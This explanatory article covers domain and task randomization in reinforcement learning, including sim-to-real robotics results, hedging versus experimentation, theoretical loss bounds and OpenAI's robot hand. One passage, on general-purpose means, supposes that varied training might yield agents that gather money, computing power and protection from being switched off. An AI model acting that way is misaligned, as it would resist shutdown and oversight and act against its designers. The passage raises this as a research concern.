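# Domain and task randomization: what varied training teaches an agent about caution, adaptation and general-purpose means

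## What is randomized in training, and why?

Domain randomization is a method for training robots and other artificial agents in simulation. The agent practices in thousands of simulated worlds that differ in friction, weight, lighting or delay, so it can't rely on behavior that works in only one of them. Task randomization applies the same idea to the task, varying its goals, rules and layouts. Engineers took up domain randomization because they wanted behavior learned in a simulator to work on a physical machine, which is hard to achieve.

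The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by practicing a task and being scored on it. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues used it to teach a robot arm to push a puck to a target spot on a table. The *policy*, the rule that turns what the arm observes into movements, is a neural network. About 25 times a second, it takes in 52 numbers (joint angles and speeds, the positions of the gripper and puck) and puts out a target angle for each of the arm's seven joints. Practice is divided into *episodes* of about four seconds, or 100 decisions, after which the simulator resets the arm and picks a new target. At each decision the arm receives a *reward* of 0 if the puck is within 7 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. The *return* is the total reward for the episode. Ignoring a discount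 on later rewards, an arm that gets the puck to the target after 60 decisions and leaves it there scores −60, and one that never gets it there scores −100. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to raise the average return.

This takes a lot of practice. The puck-pushing policy needed about 100 million decisions, which would take a real arm about 46 days of nonstop pushing. A 100-core cluster simulated them in about eight hours, with no risk of breaking anything.

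But the policy then fits the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many ways in which simulators are inaccurate. They treat bodies as perfectly rigid, simplify friction and contact, let motors deliver their full force instantly, and mostly leave out the battery, whose voltage drops under load. A policy can exploit these inaccuracies to score well with a movement that works only in the simulator. When Peng and colleagues sent the same commands to the simulated arm and the real one, the joints followed clearly different paths. A policy trained in one fixed simulator failed in all 10 of its runs on the real arm.

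Sim-to-real transfer means taking a policy trained in simulation and using it in the real world. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish the reality gap, the difference between the simulator and the real world, from the performance gap, the difference in a given policy's return between the two. Only the performance gap matters in the end, and it can shrink even if the simulator becomes no more accurate.

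### Where domain randomization came from

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces domain randomization to the 1990s, when Jakobi and coworkers added random noise to simulated sensors and motors and achieved what was arguably the first sim-to-real transfer in robotics. The current form, which varies the simulator's parameters, came with deep learning.

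Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a camera-guided drone entirely in simulated hallways with random wall textures, lighting and furniture. The simulated images were not photorealistic, but the drone flew 164 meters through a university building with six collisions. A side experiment, in which networks marked free space in 620 real images, reveals more about the method. The network trained on the randomized hallways beat one trained on a realistic reconstruction of a hallway from one of the same buildings. It also beat a network trained on the same nine simulated hallways with fixed textures and lighting, so the variation itself seems to have helped. The method still had limits, and one flight ended when the drone hit a reflective glass door, unlike anything in the training hallways.

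*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) clearly states the hypothesis behind domain randomization, that with enough variety in simulation, the real world may appear to the network as "just another variation". The network in the study located objects on a table from a single camera image and was not a policy. It was trained on simulated scenes with random colors, patterns, lights and camera positions. Its average error was about 1.5 cm on real images, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, so transfer worked but with some loss of accuracy.

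Randomizing images does not correct for a wrong motor delay, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes. To address such errors, Peng and colleagues randomized the dynamics, or how the environment responds to actions. They varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm (from a quarter of its normal value to four times it), the friction of the puck (over a fiftyfold range), the time between decisions and the noise in the sensors. With this training, a memoryless policy, which sees only the current observation, succeeded in 67% of 12 real-world runs, while a recurrent policy, which carries memory from one decision to the next, succeeded in 89% of 28.

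The runs are few, but the jump from zero is hard to attribute to chance. The choice of what to randomize also mattered. The recurrent policy's success rate fell to 29% when the time between decisions was held constant in training, and to 25% without sensor noise. Fixing the masses of the arm reduced it less, to 64%.

In symbols, write $\xi$ for one complete setting of the simulator, $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which training draws it, and $J(\theta, \xi)$ for the expected return, in world $\xi$, of a policy with weights $\theta$. Ordinary training maximizes $J(\theta, \xi_0)$ for a single setting $\xi_0$. Domain randomization, as Muratore and colleagues define it, maximizes the average over the training range:

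$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\theta, \xi)\right]$$

Because this is an average, the best behavior depends on how often each condition occurs in training. Most engineers draw $\xi$ once, at the start of an episode, and hold it fixed until the end. Muratore and colleagues find no rigorous justification for this practice, which is partly a convenience. If the sizes of stacked cubes changed at every step, for example, the cubes would lose contact or run into each other. The practice also greatly affects what an agent can learn, because if friction stays constant for a whole episode, what happens in the first second gives the agent information about the rest.

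The choice of randomization range makes a large difference. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) moved policies for two simulated walking machines from one simulator to another. Tuning the range on the target simulator raised the return by an average of 102% for one machine and 80% for the other, compared with a reasonable default. No choice of range helps if the simulator's structure is wrong. Randomization varies numbers inside one physics engine, and the survey *World Models* (2026) points out that the engine's assumptions, such as rigid contact, may be wrong at every setting.

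### From physics to goals, rules and layouts

In the formula, $\xi$ need not be physical. The puck already had a new target in every episode, which is a small case of task randomization. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a single variable, the context, that can set the starting position, the dynamics and the reward. *Explore-Go* (2024) explains that, in this framework, training for many goals, where the reward changes, and training for sim-to-real transfer, where the dynamics change, are special cases of one problem.

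In a simple example from *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an agent moves through four connected rooms. The doorways, its starting point and its goal differ from episode to episode, so it needs a general way of getting through doorways rather than a memorized route. XLand, the DeepMind game world of *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), varies much more, generating both the terrain and the games. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) extends the approach beyond robots and games to language models that operate software tools, with noisy text in place of sensor noise and failed service calls in place of faulty motors.

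Randomizing tasks as well as physics changes what training can reward. An agent trained with varied friction but always on pushing pucks can still specialize in pushing pucks. When goals vary widely, specializing in one goal helps only in episodes with that goal, and anything that serves many goals becomes more useful.

### What varies, and what the agent is told

Peng and colleagues randomized both the target's position and the friction in every episode, but gave their policy only the first of these two values. Whether the agent can observe a randomized quantity changes the problem it faces. If it observes the friction, it only has to match its movements to the value. If the friction is hidden and the policy is history-dependent, meaning that it can use earlier observations and actions, the agent can work out the friction from how the puck has moved. A memoryless policy without that information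 has to respond in the same way to all worlds that look alike at that moment.

On the real machine, the physics is normally hidden. In *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025) assume that the learner may practice in any simulator of the family but never observes the parameters of the real world. They define the best policy for such training over all policies that can use the history of the episode, so a policy can gather information as it acts.

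*Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (Iannotta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much it helps a policy to receive the randomized values, keeping the randomization the same and changing only what the policy received. The first test was a simulated pendulum whose gravity, length and mass each ranged from 0.1 to 2 times the standard value. Returns in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. A policy that received the three values averaged −384, compared with −575 for a memoryless policy that did not receive them. Policies with a second network that estimated the conditions from past motion scored from −382 to −596, depending on that network's design.

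They then had a real arm push a box with unknown mass, friction and balance. The policy without information about these properties succeeded in 32% of runs, and the best estimator on average raised this to 48%. But an estimator trained to predict the true physical values reached only 33%. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which even the true values did not always help. An ideal learner could ignore values it didn't need, so the problem in those experiments was probably the training, not the information.

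### Four possible results

Suppose a four-legged robot trains on floors that range from dry concrete to wet tile, without being told which one it is on. It could learn to take short, slow steps everywhere, giving up speed on concrete to avoid falling on tile. This is a *hedging policy*, which sacrifices some reward under likely conditions to avoid large losses under others. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu et al., 2021) compared walking policies in a simulation with varying friction, load and motor strength. The policy that received no information about these conditions succeeded 62.4% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the policy that received it. The paper attributes the difference to the first policy being very conservative.

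The robot could instead set off at a normal pace and change its gait when a foot slides. This is *implicit adaptation*, a change of behavior within an episode to fit the hidden conditions. It relies on memory, and the network's weights stay fixed. Kumar and colleagues built a robot that adapts this way, using a module that reads the last half second of movement. It succeeded 73.5% of the time in the same simulation, close to the rate of the policy with full information. In a physical test, they wrapped its feet in plastic and sent it across an oiled plastic sheet, which it crossed in 90% of runs. In the run they analyzed, the robot slipped, its internal estimate of the conditions shifted, and it recovered its stride.

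However, they had trained the module specifically to estimate the conditions, so this robot demonstrates the behavior but doesn't show that randomization alone produces it. The recurrent policy of Peng and colleagues is better evidence, because it did better on the real arm than the memoryless one without being trained to estimate the conditions.

A third possibility is that the robot stops at the edge of an unfamiliar floor and rubs a foot over it before stepping onto it. Rubbing takes time and doesn't move the robot forward, so it helps only by improving the steps that follow. This is *experimentation*, which means acting to find out something that later actions will use. The adapting robot also finds out about the floor, but as a by-product of walking. Engineers sometimes build experimentation in. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a system by Liang and coworkers that first runs a learned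 exploration policy on the real robot to identify critical physical parameters, and then plans the actual task. It is harder to say whether an agent will experiment when it is rewarded only for the task.

If the errands vary as well as the floors, so that the robot must fetch a parcel in one episode and mop a kitchen in the next, it might learn to keep its battery full, remember the dry routes and carry rubber overshoes before it knows what the next errand will be. These are examples of *general-purpose means*, the skills, information, positions, objects or influence that help with most of the goals an agent might have. The category is broad and overlaps with the other results. It includes knowing how to test a floor, and would also include control over who else may use the building.

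People concerned with AI risk care about this last result because some general-purpose means, such as money, computing power and protection from being switched off, would help a capable agent with almost any goal, including one its designers never intended. If varied training rewards whatever helps across many goals, it might produce agents that gather such means without being asked to. Such an agent could come into conflict with people even if its final goal were harmless.

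## Why does varied training reward hedging, and when does it reward finding out instead?

Domain randomization maximizes average return, which contains no term for caution or curiosity. Training therefore favors whichever of hedging, adapting or experimenting yields the highest average return. Which one does so depends largely on whether the policy has memory and how much of the episode is left for using what the agent learns.

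Let $\Pi$ be the set of all history-dependent policies. Written over policies $\pi$ instead of network weights, the averaged objective picks out

$$\pi^*_{\mathrm{DR}} = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Training has to settle on one policy before the simulator draws $\xi$. An agent that learned $\xi$ at the start of each episode could use the best policy for that world. It would average $\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \xi)]$, which is never lower than the best single policy's average and usually higher. The difference is the average loss from not knowing $\xi$. A hedging policy limits such losses without finding out $\xi$. Finding out $\xi$ removes their cause, but the agent usually has to spend time or give up reward to do it.

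### Why a fully visible simulator still hides something

Theorists model a single simulator as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the agent sees the whole state, it can act optimally without remembering earlier steps or randomizing its actions.

Under randomization, what happens next depends on the pair $(\xi, s_t)$, but the agent sees only the state $s_t$. The problem is therefore partially observed, even if the agent can see every joint and object. Chen, Hu and colleagues call this a latent Markov decision process in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2021). Because $\xi$ stays fixed for the whole episode, the best policy generally depends on the history.

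The same problem can arise without deliberate randomization. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, consider an agent that has trained on a limited set of situations and must then act in new ones. Several worlds fit its training experience, and it can't tell which one it is in. Ghosh and colleagues model this as an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observed Markov decision process whose partial observability comes from the agent's own ignorance. Each episode draws one of the worlds that are still possible. If the prior probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this process equals its expected return in the new situations, so generalizing well from limited training is the same problem as acting well under a hidden $\xi$.

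One test of the idea used pictures of clothing. The agent picks one of ten labels, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing at the same picture until it is right or has used 20 guesses. After standard training on 10,000 pictures, it either named a new picture correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until it ran out of guesses. Two modified agents matched it in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other worked through the labels from most to least likely.

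Suppose, for example, that a new picture shows a coat with probability 0.8 and a shirt with probability 0.2. An agent that always answers "coat" loses 20 points one time in five, or 4 on average. An agent that remembers its first guess can try "coat" and then "shirt", and loses 0.2 on average. A memoryless agent can't rule out a label it has already tried, so it does best by randomizing. Ghosh and colleagues derive that it should guess each label in proportion to the square root of that label's probability. Here that means guessing "coat" two-thirds of the time, for an average loss of 0.8.

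An agent can hedge by randomizing, or by choosing an action that isn't the best in any world. In a second example from Ghosh and colleagues, two worlds are equally likely and the agent has three actions. One earns 1 per step in world A and loses 2 in world B, another does the reverse, and the third, "stay", earns 0 in both. Either gamble loses 0.5 on average, so the best memoryless policy always stays, although another action would earn more in either world. Someone who watched the agent only in world A would think it had learned nothing. If the agent could see and remember its rewards, it would try one gamble, losing 0.5 on average, and then earn 1 on every later step, so its average total would be above zero by the second step.

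Some evidence suggests that this matters outside toy problems. For each of four video games, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping subsets of 200 levels, penalized them for disagreeing, and combined them so that any action one of them favored stayed possible. On new levels, the combined policy beat the standard algorithm in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 maze levels, the standard algorithm did worse on new mazes than the random policy it had started from. Part of the combined policy's gain probably comes just from using several networks, since combining them without the penalty also helped, though less.

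### Memory can help without working anything out

It is tempting to assume that memory helps because the policy uses it to estimate $\xi$. A small example from Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, shows that it doesn't have to. The system is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t, \qquad a = 1.1 \text{ or } a = -1.1$$

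We can think of $x$ as an error, such as a cart's distance from its mark, and of $u$ as the correction. Without correction, the error grows by 10% per step. If $a$ is negative, the error also changes sign at each step.

A memoryless linear rule, $u_t = k x_t$, multiplies the error by $a + k$ at each step, so the error shrinks only if $|a + k| < 1$. For $a = 1.1$ this requires $k$ between −2.1 and −0.1, and for $a = -1.1$ it requires $k$ between 0.1 and 2.1. These ranges don't overlap, so no amount of training can produce a rule of this form that stabilizes both systems.

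Now let the rule use the previous error instead of the current one: $u_t = -0.21\,x_{t-1}$. The error then follows

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t - 0.21\,x_{t-1}$$

Whether the error dies out depends on the roots of $z^2 - az + 0.21 = 0$. For $a = 1.1$ they are about 0.85 and 0.25, and for $a = -1.1$ they are the same numbers with minus signs. All are smaller than 1 in size, so the error shrinks in both systems, eventually by about 15% per step. From a starting error of 1, with no earlier error to correct, its size in both systems runs 1, 1.1, 1, 0.87, 0.75, 0.64. With $a = -1.1$ the error also changes sign at each step.

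The rule works because $a^2$ is 1.21 in both cases. Without correction, the error is multiplied by 1.21 every two steps whatever the sign of $a$, so a correction based on the previous error has the right sign in either system. The rule has one fixed coefficient and never estimates $a$, yet its correction opposes the current error in one system and has the same sign as the current error in the other, as it would if the designer had known $a$ and written a separate rule for each.

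In Peng and colleagues' tests on a real robot arm, the recurrent policy beat the memoryless one. The recurrent network may have identified the arm's dynamics, but its better score alone doesn't show that it did.

Fujinami and colleagues also tried a less contrived case, ten simulated pendulums whose mass and length each ranged from 0.5 to 5. They lengthened the rule's memory one step at a time, and its performance began to improve substantially only when it used the five most recent states. They had to search because the necessary memory length is undecidable for three or more systems, meaning no general procedure can compute it.

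Some problems require the agent to find out which system it is controlling. Fujinami and colleagues give the example $x_{t+1} = x_t + b\,u_t$ plus random noise, where $b$ is 1.1 or −1.1, so the agent doesn't know which way its push $u_t$ will move $x$. No linear rule stabilizes both versions, however much memory it has. A nonlinear rule could give one firm push, see which way $x$ moves and choose the direction of later pushes to match. A linear rule can't do this because getting the sign of $b$ requires multiplying the push by the observed movement, which is a nonlinear operation.

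Control theorists have studied such problems since 1960 under the name *dual control*, because each action both steers the system and reveals something about it. Fujinami and colleagues point out that domain randomization over unrestricted policies is much like dual control, which is generally intractable. So in practice, engineers restrict the form of the policy, and this restriction partly determines whether the agent can experiment.

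### When a test pays for itself

The following example is invented, with round numbers, to show how the averaged objective weighs hedging against finding out. A robot hand picks up cubes. It earns 5 for each success and loses 20 for each drop. Half of the training episodes use rough cubes and half use slippery ones, and the hand can't see which it has. A fast grip succeeds 98% of the time on a rough cube and 70% on a slippery one. A slow grip succeeds 93% of the time on both, but costs 0.5 in time. For example, the fast grip on a rough cube is worth $0.98 \times 5 - 0.02 \times 20 = 4.5$. The expected values are:

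| Behavior | Rough cube | Slippery cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 4.5 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| Always slow | 2.75 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Fast on rough, slow on slippery | 4.5 | 2.75 | 3.625 |

If the hand gets a single attempt, the slow grip is the better choice. The hand hedges by giving up 1.75 on rough cubes to avoid losing 5.25 on slippery ones. The designer never asked for this caution, which comes from the size of the penalty and the hand having to treat both surfaces alike.

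An episode could instead hold several attempts, or *trials*, with the same cube, with the agent's memory lasting across them. In this version, a drop subtracts 20 from the reward but doesn't end the episode, and the hand can use one trial to slide a finger over the cube, which earns nothing but reveals the surface with certainty. Over $n$ trials, testing first earns $3.625(n - 1)$ on average, and always gripping slowly earns $2.75n$. Hedging still earns slightly more with four trials (11 against 10.875), but testing earns more with five (14.5 against 13.75), and its lead grows by 0.875 with every further trial.

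The same cubes, rewards and hand can favor hedging or experimentation, depending on the episode's length. If the designer resets the agent's memory after every trial, experimenting never helps, because the agent loses the result before it can use it. Meta-reinforcement learning deliberately gives agents episodes of several trials and lets them keep their memory from one trial to the next.

The hand could also try to learn from its ordinary grips. The slow grip succeeds equally often on both surfaces, so a hand that hedges from the start never gets the evidence that would let it stop hedging. The fast grip does give evidence, but it must succeed four times in a row before it becomes the better bet for the next trial. A simple adaptive rule, which grips fast until the first drop and slowly from then on, beats constant slow gripping only when the episode has at least 11 trials. A dedicated test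 is a much more efficient way to learn in this example, but only because it is reliable and breaks nothing.

The mix of cubes also matters. If more than three-quarters of them are rough, always gripping fast does better on average than always gripping slowly, so there is no reason to hedge. At 95% rough, the test is also much less useful, because the hand would usually have chosen correctly without it. It then takes 17 trials for the test to be worthwhile.

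But a condition isn't safe to ignore just because it is rare. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in all but a tiny share of worlds can still do worse on average than acting at random, if its losses in the remaining worlds are large enough. For example, an action that earns 1 point in 99% of worlds and loses 200 points in the rest averages about −1 point.

### How much the best policy can lose

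These examples have two or three actions and known probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove more general results about the sim-to-real gap, which they define as the difference in real-world return between the best policy for the real world and the policy that domain randomization finds. This differs from the performance gap described earlier, which compares a single policy in simulation and reality.

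A hedging policy typically loses a little on every step, so its gap grows in proportion to the episode's length. In the grip example, when the cube is rough, the slow grip loses 1.75 on every trial, while the policy that tests first loses 4.5 only once. Chen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the gap of $\pi^*_{\mathrm{DR}}$ also grows more slowly than the episode's length. They point out that a policy without memory can't achieve this in the worst case.

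Their main results concern a simulator with a finite number $M$ of settings, each equally likely in training, and episodes of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. They assume that the real world exactly matches one of the settings, that training finds the best of all history-dependent policies, and that in every setting the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average.

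This last assumption rules out irreversible mistakes, much as letting the episode continue after a dropped cube does. Chen and colleagues construct a case without this assumption in which the gap grows in proportion to $H$, the worst possible rate. That makes sense because an agent can't safely find out which cliff edge is solid by stepping on it.

Under these assumptions, if every pair of settings differs clearly in the outcome of some action, the gap grows very slowly, at most like $\log^3 H$. If some settings are hard to tell apart, it grows at most like $\sqrt{H}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound on the total gap is then about 10 times as large for an episode 100 times as long, so the bound per step falls to about a tenth. Provably, no policy can beat growth of order $\sqrt{H}$ in every such problem.

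The proof starts by constructing a different policy that deliberately works out which setting it is in. When the settings differ clearly, this policy goes to the states where they differ, tries actions that distinguish them, eliminates the settings that don't fit and then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose it loses at most $C$ in every setting. Since $\pi^*_{\mathrm{DR}}$ has the highest average return, its average loss is also at most $C$. Its losses over all $M$ settings therefore add up to at most $MC$, and since no loss can be negative, its loss in the real setting is at most $MC$ too.

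This argument does not establish how $\pi^*_{\mathrm{DR}}$ behaves. Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they know only that it has the highest average. The policy might run tests, pick up information as a by-product of the task, or use a trick like the fixed rule for the two systems above. The theorem shows that an agent with memory can lose little, and that deliberate testing is one way to keep the loss small.

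The bounds are also far too loose to predict what a particular robot will do. For settings that are hard to tell apart, the bound is $\sqrt{M^3 H}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. No policy can lose more than $H$, so this bound is informative only if $H$ is larger than $M^3$. The puck-pushing arm of Peng and colleagues made 100 decisions per episode, so the bound would be uninformative with five or more settings.

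Real training ranges are usually continuous, with infinitely many values of friction or mass. Chen and colleagues extend their result to this case by replacing $1/M$ with the probability that training draws a setting close to the real one. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, object that this probability is rarely large enough in continuous problems for the bound to be useful. The objection seems right for wide randomization. Peng and colleagues varied 95 parameters, and even if each only had to fall in the correct half of its range, the chance of all 95 doing so would be about 1 in $4 \times 10^{28}$. Many of those parameters probably matter little, which would improve the odds, but the designer would have to show this to get a better bound from the theorem. Hu and colleagues instead prove a gap of order $\sqrt{H}$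 for linear systems with noisy observations, using training that minimizes the worst-case loss rather than the average.

The assumption that training finds the true optimum is also questionable. Fujinami and colleagues compared two kinds of linear controller on a harder version of their example, with $a$ equal to 2 or −2. One used the last five states, while the other had a more flexible form of memory. The flexible controller was unstable during training and ended with the higher cost. A network with enough memory to identify its world may likewise never learn to do so.

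### Finding out before training

Some of the finding out can happen before training. In *offline domain randomization*, engineers record how the real machine responds to various actions, then fit the training range to those records so that training concentrates on plausible worlds. Fickinger and colleagues prove that the fitted distribution converges on the true parameters if there is enough data and the data can distinguish those parameters from all others.

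The argument about averages shows why this helps. If the real world makes up a share $w$ of training, the loss there is at most $C/w$. Uniform randomization gives $w = 1/M$. If the fitted distribution gives the real world at least half of the probability, the bound falls from $MC$ to $2C$. Fickinger and colleagues also tighten part of the original proof, which reduces $\log^3 H$ to $\log H$ for settings that differ clearly. For large $M$ and $H$, and leaving out the other factors, the bounds compare as follows:

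| Simulator settings | Uniform randomization | Offline randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | $M^3 \log(MH)$ | $M^2 \log(MH)$ |
| Possibly hard to tell apart | $\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$ | $\sqrt{M H \log(MH)}$ |

In both rows, the upper limit on the loss is $M$ times smaller, but the actual loss may not fall by as much.

Fickinger and colleagues also consider the case where no simulator setting matches reality. This adds a penalty of $4H^2\Delta$ to the bound, where $\Delta$ is the largest difference between the real and fitted probabilities of what happens next. In a 100-step episode, a difference of 0.0025 makes the penalty as large as the highest possible return. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the errors in the simulator's structure are very small.

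Fitting the range also changes which behavior training rewards. If, according to a warehouse's records, 95% of its cubes are rough, training on that mix doesn't reward a hand for gripping every cube slowly, and it gives little reward for testing a cube unless the hand will handle that cube many times. But if the fitted range is narrow and wrong, the hand won't have practiced caution or testing for the cubes it has to handle.

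Fickinger and colleagues try to prevent this by adding a bonus for keeping the range wide. In a simulated lifting task, they estimated four masses from recorded movements. The bonus reduced the estimation error from 6.19 to 1.44 with 20 movements, and from 3.35 to 2.28 with 40. They did not report whether policies trained on the wider ranges lifted better.

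## How did randomization get OpenAI's robot hand to work?

The best-known use of domain randomization is a robot hand that OpenAI trained to turn a block in 2018 and to work a Rubik's cube in 2019. A hand is a hard test of sim-to-real transfer because its fingers constantly touch and release the object, and simulators model contact poorly. OpenAI's engineers first chose the ranges over which the simulation varied, then let an algorithm widen them. Policies trained with wider ranges did better on the real hand, but the best ones also had far more training, so the improvement can't be attributed to the wider ranges alone.

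### Turning a block

*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used the Shadow Dexterous Hand, a commercial five-fingered hand driven by tendons. A block lies on the palm, and the policy has to turn it to a target orientation. Once the block is within about 23 degrees of the target, the hand gets a new target. A run ends when the hand drops the block, spends 80 seconds on one target or reaches 50 targets in a row. The score is the number of successes, meaning targets reached.

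About 12 times a second, the policy picks a small change of angle for each joint. In simulation it then receives the reward

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

where $d_t$ is the angle, in radians, between the block's orientation and the target. It gets 5 more for reaching a target and loses 20 for dropping the block, the same amounts as in the grip example above. The angle can't exceed $\pi$, so each success earns between 5 and about 8, and one drop cancels the reward for roughly three successes.

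The simulator was only a rough copy of the hand. It turned the joints directly instead of pulling tendons, and it treated the soft fingertips as rigid. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore randomized three groups of things:

- **Physics.** They varied the size of the block by 5% either way, masses by 50%, friction by 30%, and the damping of the joints from 0.3 to 3 times the standard value. Each value stayed fixed for a whole episode.
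- **Effects missing from the simulator.** They added delays, slack in the motors, small random pushes on the block, and moments when the tracking system loses sight of a marker.
- **Noise in the observations.** They added errors to the measured positions of the fingertips and the block.

They then trained five policies, four of them with some or all of this left out, and gave each one 10 runs on the real hand:

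| Randomized in training | Mean successes | Median | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 18.8 | 13 | 50 |
| Everything except observation noise | 15.1 | 8.5 | 45 |
| Everything except physics | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
| Everything except the missing effects | 3.5 | 2 | 16 |
| Nothing | 1.1 | 0 | 6 |

This is a good comparison because all five policies took turns on the same hand, so wear affected them about equally. Randomizing the physics and randomizing the missing effects were both necessary. With either left out, the policy did little better than with no randomization at all, presumably because one kind of mismatch is enough to make the hand drop the block. The difference from leaving out observation noise could be chance, since a single policy's scores ranged from 1 to 50. The motion-capture system that tracked the block was very accurate, so there was little noise to prepare for. When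 cameras tracked the block instead, leaving out the noise cut the median score from 11.5 to 3.5.

Randomization made training much slower. Without it, the policy needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn the task. With everything randomized, it needed about 100 years to perform as well in the harder, randomized simulation. On 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors, training took 50 hours instead of an hour and a half. The policy also needed memory, since versions without it did worse both in simulation and on the physical hand.

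The fully randomized policy did much better in simulation, with a median of 50 rotations in a row, than on the physical hand, with a median of 13. Locking a wrist joint that often led to drops raised the median on the hand to 28.5, although those runs took place at a different time. With an eight-sided prism, the median was 5. With a ball, the hand never completed more than a few rotations in a row, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suspect this was partly because they hadn't randomized anything related to rolling. Someone choosing randomization ranges manually has to guess which quantities will matter, and by how much.

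### Letting the algorithm widen the ranges

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated part of that choice. Engineers still decide which quantities can vary, but an algorithm called *automatic domain randomization* sets the ranges, widening each one as the policy learns to cope with it. It works like this:

1. Set every parameter to its calibrated value. All ranges have zero width, so there is only one environment.
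2. Pick a parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper end of its current range. Draw the other parameters from their own ranges.
3. Run the policy for one episode and record its successes, up to a maximum of 50.
4. After 240 such episodes at the same end of the same range, take the average. If it is 20 or more, move that end outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or less, move it inward by 0.02. Otherwise leave it. Then clear the record and start again.

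About half of the episodes are tests of this kind. In the rest, the algorithm draws every parameter from its range. The policy learns from both kinds of episode.

The step of 0.02 is in the algorithm's own units. For the size of the Rubik's cube, a setting of $\lambda$ means an edge of $5.7\,e^{0.15\lambda}$ cm, so the first step outward makes the largest cube about 0.17 mm bigger. Here is an invented run for the upper end of that range:

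| Batch of 240 episodes | Largest $\lambda$ | Largest edge | Average successes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.700 cm | 24 | Widen to 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 5.717 cm | 21 | Widen to 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 5.734 cm | 16 | None |
| 4 | 0.04 | 5.734 cm | 9 | Narrow to 0.02 |

The average can fall even if the cube hasn't grown, because the other ranges may have widened in the meantime. By the end of the actual training, the cube's edge length ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Reaching the upper end alone took about 49 net steps outward, and so at least 11,760 test episodes.

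To measure how varied the training has become, Akkaya and colleagues use the average logarithm of the widths. If parameter $i$ ranges from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$ and there are $d$ parameters, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

in units called nats per dimension. If one range has a width of 2 and another a width of 0.5, their logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, and the entropy is 0. In general, $e^{\mathcal{H}}$ is a typical width (the geometric mean), so a negative entropy means that the typical range is narrower than 1. The measure says little about difficulty. A width of 1 could make a huge difference for friction and hardly any for the mass of a finger.

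The algorithm tests the ends of the ranges one parameter at a time, so it may miss a failure that occurs only when the cube is both very large and very slippery. It also can't vary anything that the simulator leaves out. To compensate, Akkaya and colleagues added a small neural network with random weights, redrawn for each episode, which pushed on the object and interfered with the motor commands. In simulation, this worked better than a network trained to be a difficult opponent, and they think this was because variety helped more than a strong opponent would have.

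Starting with narrow ranges also makes learning faster. In another simulated test, Akkaya and colleagues compared a policy whose ranges grew from zero with new policies trained on fixed ranges that the algorithm had reached earlier. They scored every policy on the ranges set by hand in 2018. The policy with growing ranges improved much faster than the others, which took longer to learn the wider their ranges were.

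### Results on the real hand

Akkaya and colleagues first went back to the block, again with 10 runs per policy. The first three automatic policies in this table are snapshots of a single policy as it trained:

| Policy | Training | Entropy | Mean successes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges | 13.8 days | −0.35 at most | 2.7 | 1 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, medium | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 3.2 | 2 |
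| Automatic, large | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, XL | Longer, with more computers | 0.31 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, XXL | Longer, with more computers | 0.39 | 32.0 | 42 |

The Rubik's cube is harder because the hand has to hold the whole cube while turning one face. Ordinary software solves the puzzle, and the policy only controls the hand to carry out the moves. The hand flips the cube to bring the right face to the top, then turns that face by 90 degrees.

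Akkaya and colleagues had the hand scramble a solved cube, which is as hard as solving one and easier to set up. They used a single scramble, drawn at random by the official competition method. It required 26 face turns and 17 flips, each counted as one success, for a total of 43. The best policy averaged 26.8 successes over 10 runs. It completed at least half of the scramble in six runs, including two in which it completed all of it and one in which it stopped one move short of completing it.

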